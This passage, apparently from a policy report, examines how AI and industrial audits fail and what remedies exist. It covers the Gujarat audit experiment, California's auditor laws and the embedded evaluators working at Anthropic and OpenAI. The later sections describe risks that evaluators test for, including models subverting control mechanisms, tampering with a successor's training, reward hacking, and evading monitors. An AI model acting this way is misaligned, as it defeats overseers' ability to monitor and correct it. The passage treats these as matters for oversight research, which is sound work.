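| Competence | The assessor runs the wrong test or misreads the result |
| Adequate access | The assessor never sees the version or records that would reveal the fault |
| Fixed criteria | The vendor or the assessor picks a threshold after seeing the results |
| Freedom to publish | The vendor hides bad reports and advertises good ones |
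| Liability for error | The assessor loses nothing by approving a faulty model |

A single failure can make a report misleading. Even if New York's auditors of hiring software were all honest and skilled, job seekers were still misled about the software on the market if the auditors' clients published only the good results. Where there are no agreed criteria yet, as is often the case in AI, the NTIA recommends that auditors disclose their methods and their criteria for independence so that others can evaluate the auditors too.

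### Why might an assessor go easy on a client?

The vendor usually chooses the assessor, pays it and decides whether to hire it again. Suppose the assessor makes $100,000 a year in profit from the vendor, and a harsh report would make the vendor 30 percentage points more likely to switch to another assessor. The harsh report would then cost the assessor $30,000 in expected profit over the next year alone.

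People usually reply that assessors also have a reputation to protect. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by a group that campaigns for AI legislation, cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books and collapsed as a result. If exposure of a false report would cost the AI assessor $2 million in business from other clients, leniency is profitable only while the chance of exposure is below 1.5%. Repeat business can also encourage strictness, because vendors would want to hire strict firms if cities refused reports from lenient ones.

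But Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts after spending almost ninety years building its reputation. The threat also depends on somebody discovering the error. Enron's investors found out when the company went bankrupt, but a claimant whose payment stops may never learn that a model was involved. So the chance of exposure may be very low in AI unless someone rechecks the assessors' work. If a second team rechecked one report in ten and could always spot a false one, the expected cost of leniency in the example would be $200,000.

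A company can influence its assessor even without paying a fee. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises the independence rules of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that mostly study advanced AI. Bak-Coleman says the rules' employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The rules also cannot remove the hope of future access. An evaluator who needs a company's permission to test its next model has a reason to judge the current one leniently.

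In an earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traced how staff move between these organisations and AI companies, and which donors they share. Such ties give evaluators a motive to be lenient, but a motive is weaker evidence against them than a report that turned out to be false. The ties are also hard to avoid, because people who understand advanced AI have often worked for the companies that build it.

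Small assessors are the most vulnerable to pressure from clients, since losing one could put them out of business. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* therefore proposes an independently run fund to pay for assessments.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on who should choose and pay the auditor comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which required plants with a high potential to pollute to submit yearly environmental audits. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system.

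They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. The 240 plants in the control group kept hiring their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers changed the audits for two years:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Technical staff revisited a random sample of the plants soon after the audit and took the same pollution readings again.
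- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The researchers also took independent readings at control plants, so they could measure how honest the auditors were under both systems. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which is hard to explain by careless measurement.

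Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a standard. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time also reported more truthfully under the new one. They evidently knew how to measure pollution, so the old system's main problem was its incentives.

Plants in the reformed group then polluted less. Their emissions, averaged across pollutants, fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the control group. This is a modest change for a typical plant, but most of it came from the plants with the highest emissions. The regulator was also most likely to punish these plants, so they had the most to fear from an honest report. In Bovens's terms, better information changed the actors' behaviour because a forum was prepared to act on it. If the regulator had ignored the reports, the auditors might have become more honest without any reduction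 in pollution.

The experiment is strong evidence that ordinary commercial reputation did not keep these auditors honest. But the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and rechecks together, so the results do not show how much each contributed. A government that adopted only central payment could not count on the same effect.

Pollution is also easier to recheck than most things an AI auditor examines, because a second team can measure the same chimney a few weeks later. A second AI auditor could similarly recalculate an impact ratio from the same data, or rerun a test on the same version of the welfare model. But they would have more trouble rechecking a judgement that the vendor had considered the risks to claimants "adequately".

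### A privacy seal that attracted the wrong websites

A lenient assessor may also attract the clients with the most to hide. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* (Edelman, 2011) studied TRUSTe, a company that sold privacy seals to websites. The study compared sites with the seal to others on a list of more than half a million. It used ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested whether sites spread unwanted software or spammed people who signed up.

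SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of the sites with the seal untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others. A visitor with no other information should therefore have trusted a site slightly less if it displayed the seal. This may partly be because sites with the seal were more often commercial and had more opportunity to misbehave, but a substantial difference remained when Edelman compared only complex commercial sites.

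The seal probably attracted dubious sites rather than making sites worse. An honest, well-known site gains little from a seal, while a dubious site can use one to win over suspicious visitors. If the requirements are easy to meet, dubious sites apply in greater numbers, which economists call adverse selection. Sites with a competing seal from the Better Business Bureau, which had stricter requirements, were slightly more trustworthy than average.

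TRUSTe mainly certified a site's privacy policy and practices, which was not exactly what SiteAdvisor tested. A site could follow its published policy and still send a lot of spam. But most visitors would not have known this, just as the city's data lead could think a certificate covering the vendor's management system meant its model had been approved.

TRUSTe also failed to do some of the checks it advertised. In 2014, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that the company had skipped yearly recertification in more than 1,000 cases, and TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000. That is about $200 per missed check, which may be less than a proper check would have cost.

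### The French breast implants

TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, was the notified body for Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French breast implant manufacturer. It approved PIP's quality system, which allowed PIP to put the CE mark on its products. For years, PIP secretly filled most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone described in its documents. Hundreds of thousands of women worldwide received PIP implants. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported unusually many ruptures.

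The European Union's Court of Justice described the certifier's work in *Schmitt* (2017), a case brought by a German patient. Between 1998 and 2008, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times, always announcing the visit in advance, and never examined the company's business records or had the implants inspected. Invoices might have shown that PIP was buying far too little medical silicone for the number of implants it made.

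TÜV Rheinland argued that PIP had deceived it too, and that its job was to check the quality system rather than the implants. The first point is fair, since PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before visits. An assessor with no financial interest could have made the same mistake under the same rules, so central payment alone might not have prevented the scandal. Surprise visits and tests of implants bought from hospitals would have been more useful.

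The court partly accepted the second argument. It ruled that the law at the time did not generally require notified bodies to make surprise visits, test products or read business records, but that they did have to take all necessary steps once there was evidence that a product might not comply. French appeal courts found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021, about eleven years after the fraud came to light. Liability this late does little for the patients and may not worry a certifier's current managers much.

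The EU has since required notified bodies to make at least one unannounced visit every five years to manufacturers of medical devices like these. An AI assessor could similarly test the model a city uses without telling the vendor when. Otherwise, the vendor could submit a carefully prepared version and sell a different one.

### California regulates the auditors

California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was creating its own auditing rules before national and international standards were ready.

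The first law, SB 813, creates a voluntary status for assessors called "independent verification organizations". GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text. By January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for the status, covering expertise, conflicts of interest and freedom from the assessed company's control. It must also write procedures for suspending assessors on grounds such as misrepresentation or poor cybersecurity.

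An assessor may charge the company it assesses market rates, but the fee cannot depend on the result. This prevents a company from paying only for a pass. It would not have solved the problem in Gujarat, because an auditor on a fixed fee can still hope the client will hire it again next year.

Designated assessors must report to the state every year on their methods and on changes to their funding that affect their independence. The law does not require them to publish what they find about each AI system, and it does not require any company to hire an assessor.

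According to the drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version of the bill would have protected developers of certified models in court. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person could show otherwise. This would have given developers a much stronger reason to get certified, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in court but does not settle the case.

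The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register. From 2029, only registered auditors may conduct a "covered AI audit", which means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) includes several rules on independence:

- Auditors cannot take on a client if another interest or relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their judgement. A reasonable audit fee does not count as such an interest by itself.
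- They cannot audit work that they did for the client themselves.
- A person cannot look for a job with the client while taking part in the audit.
- A person who had a major role in the audited work as the client's employee must wait 12 months before auditing it.

An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit. The final law dropped this ban, so an auditor who hopes to be hired by the client still has a reason to please it.

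Registration does not establish that an auditor is competent. The law requires auditors to have the skills an audit needs, but they register by submitting a description of their services, procedures and any certifications they hold, without taking an exam. They must follow widely recognised standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", so this requirement has little effect where no such standards exist.

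The audit report must describe any important gaps in the auditor's access, which would help the city judge how far to trust a favourable result. But the law gives the auditor no right to the missing material, and the report goes to the audited company, which does not have to publish it. The city would need to request the report in its contract.

The state may investigate an auditor after receiving a report of misconduct. New York also depends on complaints, but here auditors cannot retaliate against employees who report violations. This is an important improvement because an employee who saw a colleague change a result would know much more than a rejected job applicant does. If the state finds a violation, it can refer the case to the Attorney General and, after giving the auditor a chance to correct the problem, remove it from the register. Licensed accountants who follow their own profession's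 standards are exempt from several of these rules, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints about them.

Removal from the register could be a serious penalty for a firm that only does audits, but it does not compensate anyone who relied on a false report. In NTIA's *Ecosystem Requirements*, ForHumanity, a non-profit that works on AI audits, recommends making auditors liable for "false assurance of compliance". Liability would give auditors a direct reason to be careful, but it could also raise the price of audits or lead auditors to word their conclusions so cautiously that readers learn little.

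### Virginia, Britain and a federal clearinghouse

Virginia considered licensing assessors but ordered a study instead. According to VPAP's *HB797* (2026), the bill as introduced would have let assessors apply to a state agency for a licence. The act in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) directs a legislative commission to evaluate whether such a framework is feasible and, if it recommends one, to also consider licensing. The companion act, the Virginia General Assembly's *CHAPTER 426*, required the report by 1 November 2026.

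The study concerns standards for preventing personal injury and property damage. A wrongly stopped welfare payment or an unfair job rejection does not easily fit either category. Licensed assessors might therefore do little for the people covered by most of New York's hiring audits, unless the legislature broadened that purpose.

Britain's approach is to develop a profession before regulating it. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in the British AI assurance market, which was worth about £1 billion in 2024. Specialist third-party firms made up a relatively small part of that market. The government identified uneven quality, a shortage of skills and poor access to information as obstacles. It planned to convene experts to write a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and guidance on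 what information assessors need, as steps towards professional certification.

These plans mainly address competence and access. A code of ethics may help honest assessors resist a client's pressure, but the client would still choose and pay them. The government also hopes assurance will become a large export industry, but a market can grow quickly without high standards, as accountants have warned about SOC 2 reports.

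The closest proposal to the Gujarat system is the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh. It proposes that Congress create a federal body to accredit AI auditors, collect fees from companies that join, and assign an auditor to each audit. A company would no longer pick its auditor, so the auditor could report a serious fault without losing the company's next contract.

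Joining the clearinghouse would be optional, however, whereas the factories in Gujarat could not choose the old system if they disliked their new auditor. An AI company with a serious fault to hide could stay out unless customers or insurers insisted on membership. Staying out would begin to look suspicious if most careful companies joined, but the scheme would first have to attract them.

Central payment also makes auditors dependent on whoever runs the pool. Garcia and Siegel Singh themselves warn that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies more vulnerable to partisan influence. A clearinghouse could assign auditors by lottery to limit favouritism, but officials could still influence the results by choosing whom to accredit. Random rechecks, as in Gujarat, would help show whether accredited auditors were accurate.

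| Remedy | Conditions it helps to meet | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 | Competence, fixed criteria and part of independence | The client chooses and pays; no right of access or duty to publish findings |
| California's AB 1405 | Part of independence, and a penalty for misconduct | The client chooses and pays; no test of competence, right of access or duty to publish |
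| Virginia's HB 797 | None yet | Everything, until the legislature acts on the study |
| British roadmap | Competence and, through guidance, access | The client chooses and pays; the measures are voluntary |
| Federal clearinghouse | Independence from the payer, and competence | Companies that do not join |

### What independence cannot fix

In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published by the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) in September 2026, Bogen and two colleagues list eight factors they consider necessary for third-party assessment to work and survey American proposals. Some of their concerns would remain even if assessors were completely independent. They warn that a badly designed system could overlook the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. Their example of a narrow scope is New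 York's hiring law, under which honest auditors could do nothing about employers that considered themselves exempt.

The assessor also needs a test that measures the right thing. The companion survey, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), notes that reliable AI evaluations are difficult to construct, that people may use a system in unpredicted ways, and that experts disagree about the main risks. In Gujarat, the auditors had a legal limit and an established way of measuring soot. An assessor of the welfare model might have neither, and could honestly report that the model is fair because a poor test failed to find the fault. A second assessor using the same test would probably agree, so rechecks would not reveal the mistake. To find it, someone would have to compare the model's decisions with what later turned out to be true about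 the claimants.

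## How are the developers of the most capable AI models held to account?

Some harms from AI are recognisable, such as a wrongly stopped welfare payment. Companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier developers, also have to consider harms that have never happened, such as a model working against its developer's attempts to control it. Much of the evidence about these risks is confidential, so outsiders have judged frontier developers mostly by what the developers chose to publish. In the autumn of 2026, however, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting some assessors work inside their companies.

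### What the companies publish about themselves

A safety framework is a company's own policy on severe risks. It typically lists dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and sets out what the company will do if a model acquires them. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework. When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a "system card" with the results of its safety tests. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also publishes Risk Reports, in which it argues for its view of how serious the remaining risks are.

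The framework contains the criteria and the system card contains the evidence, much as in a checklist. But the company writes both, and it can revise a criterion that its next model is likely to fail.

Two indexes turn such documents into scores. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures how much companies disclose. Its 100 indicators cover matters such as the source of training data, and a company earns one point for each it satisfies. In the December 2025 edition, IBM came first with 95 points, while xAI and Midjourney had 14 each. The average was 40, down from 58 in 2024. Part of that fall may be due to changes in the index, because the researchers had revised the indicators and added companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. A company can earn points by candidly describing weak tests, so a high score doesn't mean that a model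 is safe.

The AI Safety Index grades what companies do as well as what they disclose. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, asks a panel of experts to grade companies using public information and the companies' survey answers. The December 2025 edition covered eight companies and 35 indicators, and the best overall grade was a C+, for Anthropic and OpenAI. These grades come closer to what the public wants to know, but another panel might grade the same evidence differently, and a campaigning organisation chose both the questions and the panel.

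The experts also depend on what companies tell them. In survey answers published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI reported that it had commissioned outside testing of its o3 model before release. It named the American and British AI safety institutes and three independent groups as testers, and said they had received early versions of the model as well as the final candidates. Readers can check most of this only by asking the testers, who had signed confidentiality agreements.

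### Why audit the whole company?

An alternative to scoring public documents is to let auditors see confidential ones. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors verify frontier developers' safety and security claims and judge their practices against relevant standards. They define "frontier" systems as those no more than a year behind the best.

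Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company because testing a model reveals little about the people and computers around it. A model might refuse to help with a cyberattack in every test, but if the company stores it on a badly protected server, a thief could copy it and train it to stop refusing. The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the model, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI.

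Timing is another reason. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, points out that outside evaluators often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. By then, the company's own staff may have been using it for months. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) warns that a model could do serious damage during that period, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. Detecting this would depend on the company's monitoring, which tests of the finished model would not examine. Apollo also argues that final tests could not have caught a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published this, so it had an interest in persuading companies to admit outside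 evaluators.

Auditors with different amounts of access can support different conclusions. Brundage and colleagues therefore define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which in outline work like this:

| Level | What the auditor does | What a reader can conclude | Feasibility in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company | Mainly how a particular system behaves, if the company's information is right | The best existing practice |
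| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company | Something about the company as well as its models | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes still fewer assumptions for granted | More about the company, though it may still have hidden something important | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Checks thoroughly enough to detect deception by the company | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything significant | Not yet feasible |

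If a developer claims to monitor everything its models do inside the company, an auditor at AAL-1 might test one model and read the company's description of its monitoring. At AAL-2, the auditor could also interview the monitoring team and look through its records. At AAL-4, the auditor would have to establish that the company wasn't running a copy of the model that was missing from those records. This is difficult because the auditor would need a reliable way to account for all the company's computers.

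Unlike accountants' limited and reasonable assurance, the levels describe both how much of the company an auditor examined and how confident the auditor is. They would make it easier to see when two "independent audits" had little in common. But Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the right level for a given purpose is complex. A company could also still advertise a low level to customers unfamiliar with the scale.

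They also want auditors to state the assumptions behind a conclusion, and the conclusion to lapse when one of those assumptions stops being true. A new release or a serious incident would trigger another review, and software would continuously check things that change quickly, such as a model's settings.

The paper is a proposal, so there is no evidence yet that its scheme would find more faults than existing tests. Its 48 authors include staff from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and AIUC, all of which assess AI or sell related services and could get more work if companies adopted the scheme. The paper does propose a check on auditors, a non-profit body that could revoke their accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees American accounting firms.

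### How much control did companies keep over outside tests?

*Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) sets out OpenAI's terms for outside assessors. OpenAI reviewed and approved their publications to protect confidential information and check the facts. Extracts from its contracts show that it defined confidential information broadly, to include the terms of the contract and anything an assessor discovered by using a model that was still unreleased when the assessor wanted to publish. OpenAI offered to pay all its assessors, though some declined, and no payment depended on the results.

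Assessors could still influence the company under these terms. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, OpenAI retrained it to test how far, at worst, a criminal could make it help with biological or cyber attacks. It asked outside assessors to review this method rather than repeat the work. They recommended changes, and OpenAI published which ones it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. This is a good example of what Bovens calls discussion between an actor and a forum, although the assessors had no power to stop the release.

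METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, assessed several companies in early 2026 without waiting for them to release anything. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave it access to its most capable internal models, including their raw "chains of thought", the text in which a model reasons before it answers. The companies also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR sent each company a private report, then wrote a public report after each company had approved what it could disclose.

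METR is funded by donations, so it does not depend on fees from the companies it assesses. But it accepts free use of their models and needs their permission to see anything confidential. This is the dependence on future access that Bak-Coleman criticised.

METR has nevertheless published unwelcome findings. In February 2026, Anthropic argued in a Risk Report that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating AI research. METR (2026) found that the argument did not adequately support this conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report, and published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences. This shows that an outside reviewer can get a company to improve its argument. It is weaker evidence that the company became safer, because a company can explain its reasoning better without changing how it trains or monitors a model.

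### METR inside Anthropic

In October, Anthropic went further and gave a METR team "employee-like" access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees received workspace and company equipment and could use internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explained that Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive information but cannot veto their conclusions.

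In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but believes that publishing all the evidence could help malicious users or competitors. It therefore lets independent evaluators see the evidence and report their conclusions. Evaluators must have expertise in advanced models and hold no shares in the company they evaluate. They include SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and Anthropic is in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

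The first results, published on 5 November, show what an assessor can learn from access. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with METR's account of the private version. In private, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

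The public statement was therefore accurate but gave the wrong impression of how close Anthropic was to the line. An outsider with only the public report could not have known this. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

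Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

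Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible. If it has found a way to make AI research much faster, publishing the method could speed up the development that METR was assessing. But some of the redacted evidence was hard to interpret. METR reports that much of it had several plausible readings, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to put it together. Another expert might read the same evidence differently, and readers can't check whether one would. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same chimney. The closest equivalent here would be a second group of assessors with the same access and no knowledge of METR's conclusions.

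Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks secrecy also holds back the science. There is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Companies report results on tests of a model's behaviour, but training may simply have taught the model to do well on them. Companies also rarely make safety claims precise enough for an assessor to verify or refute. Cotra worries that talk of "auditing" and "verifying" assumes better methods than exist, and argues that researchers can't develop common standards if assessors' judgements aren't transparent.

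Access and expertise won't fully make up for this. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, also emphasised the need for repeatable tests. If two assessors run the same test, they can at least tell whether they disagree about the result or its interpretation.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September to give outside evaluators employee-level access too. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations, but their assignments are narrower than his promise suggested.

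Apollo Research has the most detailed one. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that control them or their successors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
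2. Strong tests do not provoke it.
3. Models have not attempted it during use inside the company.
4. If a model did reason about subversion, someone could detect it.

Evidence could refute these claims, which makes them the kind that Cotra found missing. A single clear attempt by a model inside OpenAI would refute the third. Confirming them is harder. If Apollo finds no attempt, there may have been none, or the monitors may have missed it, so confidence in the third claim depends partly on the fourth.

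METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for successful results. It can examine versions of the model from different stages of that run and set its own priorities within agreed limits. OpenAI also intends to have METR test its monitoring.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will review how OpenAI tests its own models for deception, manipulation and "reward hacking" (getting a high score by cheating). Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce's staff can look at selected internal tests and many transcripts from earlier training and testing. They can request more access, and Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.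 OpenAI must approve each staff member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

The fourth organisation, Goodfire, studies what happens inside models. It will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make the models safer. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work may well improve safety, but it is closer to consulting than to an independent audit.

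| Assessor | What it examines | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from the company's models, starting with how far AI speeds up AI research | Employee-like | No veto; Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert control, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
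| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Independent, with possible redactions and delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts | Editorial control, but no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Model internals | Findings as the work progresses |

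Transluce will have access to at least one internal-only model, but it can publish results only for released models. Apollo argued that some of the worst risks arise before release, so the public may learn least about the most important models. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, will receive Transluce's unredacted report, so it can act as a forum for the findings. But the committee belongs to the same organisation, and outsiders will not be able to see whether it asked good questions.

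OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This was one of the seven principles that Constantin (2026) reported in September in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. Computer security researchers often accept such a delay because criminals could exploit a weakness as soon as they read about it. That reason is less convincing if assessors find that nobody was monitoring a model, since an outsider could hardly exploit that.

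Many safety researchers consider the programme far weaker than what Altman had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz agrees that OpenAI has not kept the promise, but welcomes the programme because the assessors are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to admit them. OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, which would better test whether the restrictions were temporary.

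The terms on which outside evaluators work have already improved since 2025, when OpenAI kept its contract terms confidential and approved publications in advance. Transluce has now published its main terms, and Apollo Research insisted on the right to explain publicly what limited its work. Readers can use this information to judge how much to trust a favourable report.

### Can employees speak to the assessors?

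Documents rarely explain everything, so assessors also need to talk to staff. When METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in 2025, its non-public evidence consisted of internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. An engineer might mention a recurring monitor failure that an assessor who had read only the manual would not know to ask about.

A dispute at OpenAI has made such conversations look riskier for employees. On 9 October 2026, the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both accounts. OpenAI says an investigation found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse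 the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three also said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what they had permission to share. Both accounts could be partly right, because someone can break a confidentiality rule while trying to help an assessor. Companies do need such rules, because a leak could expose customers' data or help someone steal a model.

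In its *Raising Concerns Policy* (January 2026), OpenAI promises to protect employees from retaliation if they raise concerns in good faith, and expects them to use the channels the policy describes. An employee who answers an assessor's question may not think of this as raising a concern. With clear written permission to answer, employees would know what is allowed, and the company could still punish real leaks. California's new ban on retaliation will not settle the matter, because it stops auditors from punishing their own staff.

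OpenAI signed the agreements with METR and the other assessors less than six weeks after announcing the dismissals. The agreements include a procedure for conversations with employees. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish information from such a conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions.

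Suppose an employee tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. The employee may be mistaken, so it is reasonable to look for confirmation. If Apollo finds the gap in the monitor's log, it can use that evidence, though OpenAI has the right to request redactions. If there is no log and OpenAI will not confirm the story, readers may learn only that Apollo could not settle a question about monitoring. The procedure protects OpenAI from false rumours, but it also gives the company some control over whether readers learn of real problems. It also doesn't help if an employee is too worried to tell Apollo about the monitor.

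### The White House accord

The embedded assessors work under private agreements, which a company could decline to renew. In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, frontier developers made similar promises to the US government. The accord, which originally set no dates, has four layers: an internal safety team, an external auditor, technical controls on the models, and an independent committee of the board.

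Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported on 6 December that the six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had now agreed to deadlines. Microsoft and Amazon are not signatories.

| Layer | By 31 December 2026 | By 31 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety team | The company has its own staff watching over the safety of its models | – |
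| Auditor | The company has engaged an outsider | – |
| Technical controls | The company has published its plans, with dates | The controls have to meet a minimum standard that the company sets itself |
| Board committee | – | Independent members meet, if possible, to check whether the company has kept its promises |

The layers could reinforce one another. If the auditor found that a control did not work, the board committee could order the company to fix it, and the internal team could check that the fix lasted. The auditor's findings would then have consequences, which they often lack. But the companies set the auditors no deadline, and they only "aim" to hold the board meeting.

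A committee that meets in January may therefore have little to review. Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI began in early December and should end around mid-January. Apollo's four months will last until at least mid-March if they began with the announcement. A company that hires its first auditor on 31 December would have a month to agree the scope, provide access and report the findings to the board. An audit of a whole frontier developer would probably involve thousands of records and many interviews.

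The accord also does not define a qualified auditor. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as fulfilling its commitments under the accord, and he finds this plausible. But OpenAI's assessors range from METR, which sets its own priorities within agreed limits, to Goodfire, whose main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Another company could report that it had an external auditor after hiring a consultancy to read its safety policy. Such a review might not even reach AAL-1 on Brundage and colleagues' scale.

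The accord is voluntary, so a company that misses a deadline does not break the law, but it would still face some pressure. The White House published the commitments on 3 December, so journalists can ask each company in January who its auditor is and what that auditor is allowed to see. Bovens counts bad publicity as a possible consequence. Publicity works better against a missed deadline than against a superficial audit, because anyone can notice a missed deadline.

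### A yearly audit by law

Unlike California, Illinois requires frontier developers to undergo independent audits. Its SB 315 requires an audit every year, so a company covered by the law cannot stop being audited after an unfavorable report.

A yearly audit requirement also gives auditors a regular chance to follow up on earlier findings. If an auditor reported one year that nobody monitored a company's internal models, the next auditor could begin by checking whether somebody now does. Employers in New York often erased the record of earlier audits by replacing each posted audit with the new one. An earlier report would be most useful if the new auditor could read all of it, because a redacted version might omit the evidence needed to check whether a problem was fixed.

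Even yearly audits are too infrequent to keep up with new models. In its November review, METR assessed models from mid-July, less than four months earlier, and still had to judge whether they had crossed a threshold "at the time". A legal duty can ensure that someone checks, but for decisions about training and internal use, the assessor would need to be present while the company makes them.

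## What would each method find in the same system, and at what cost?

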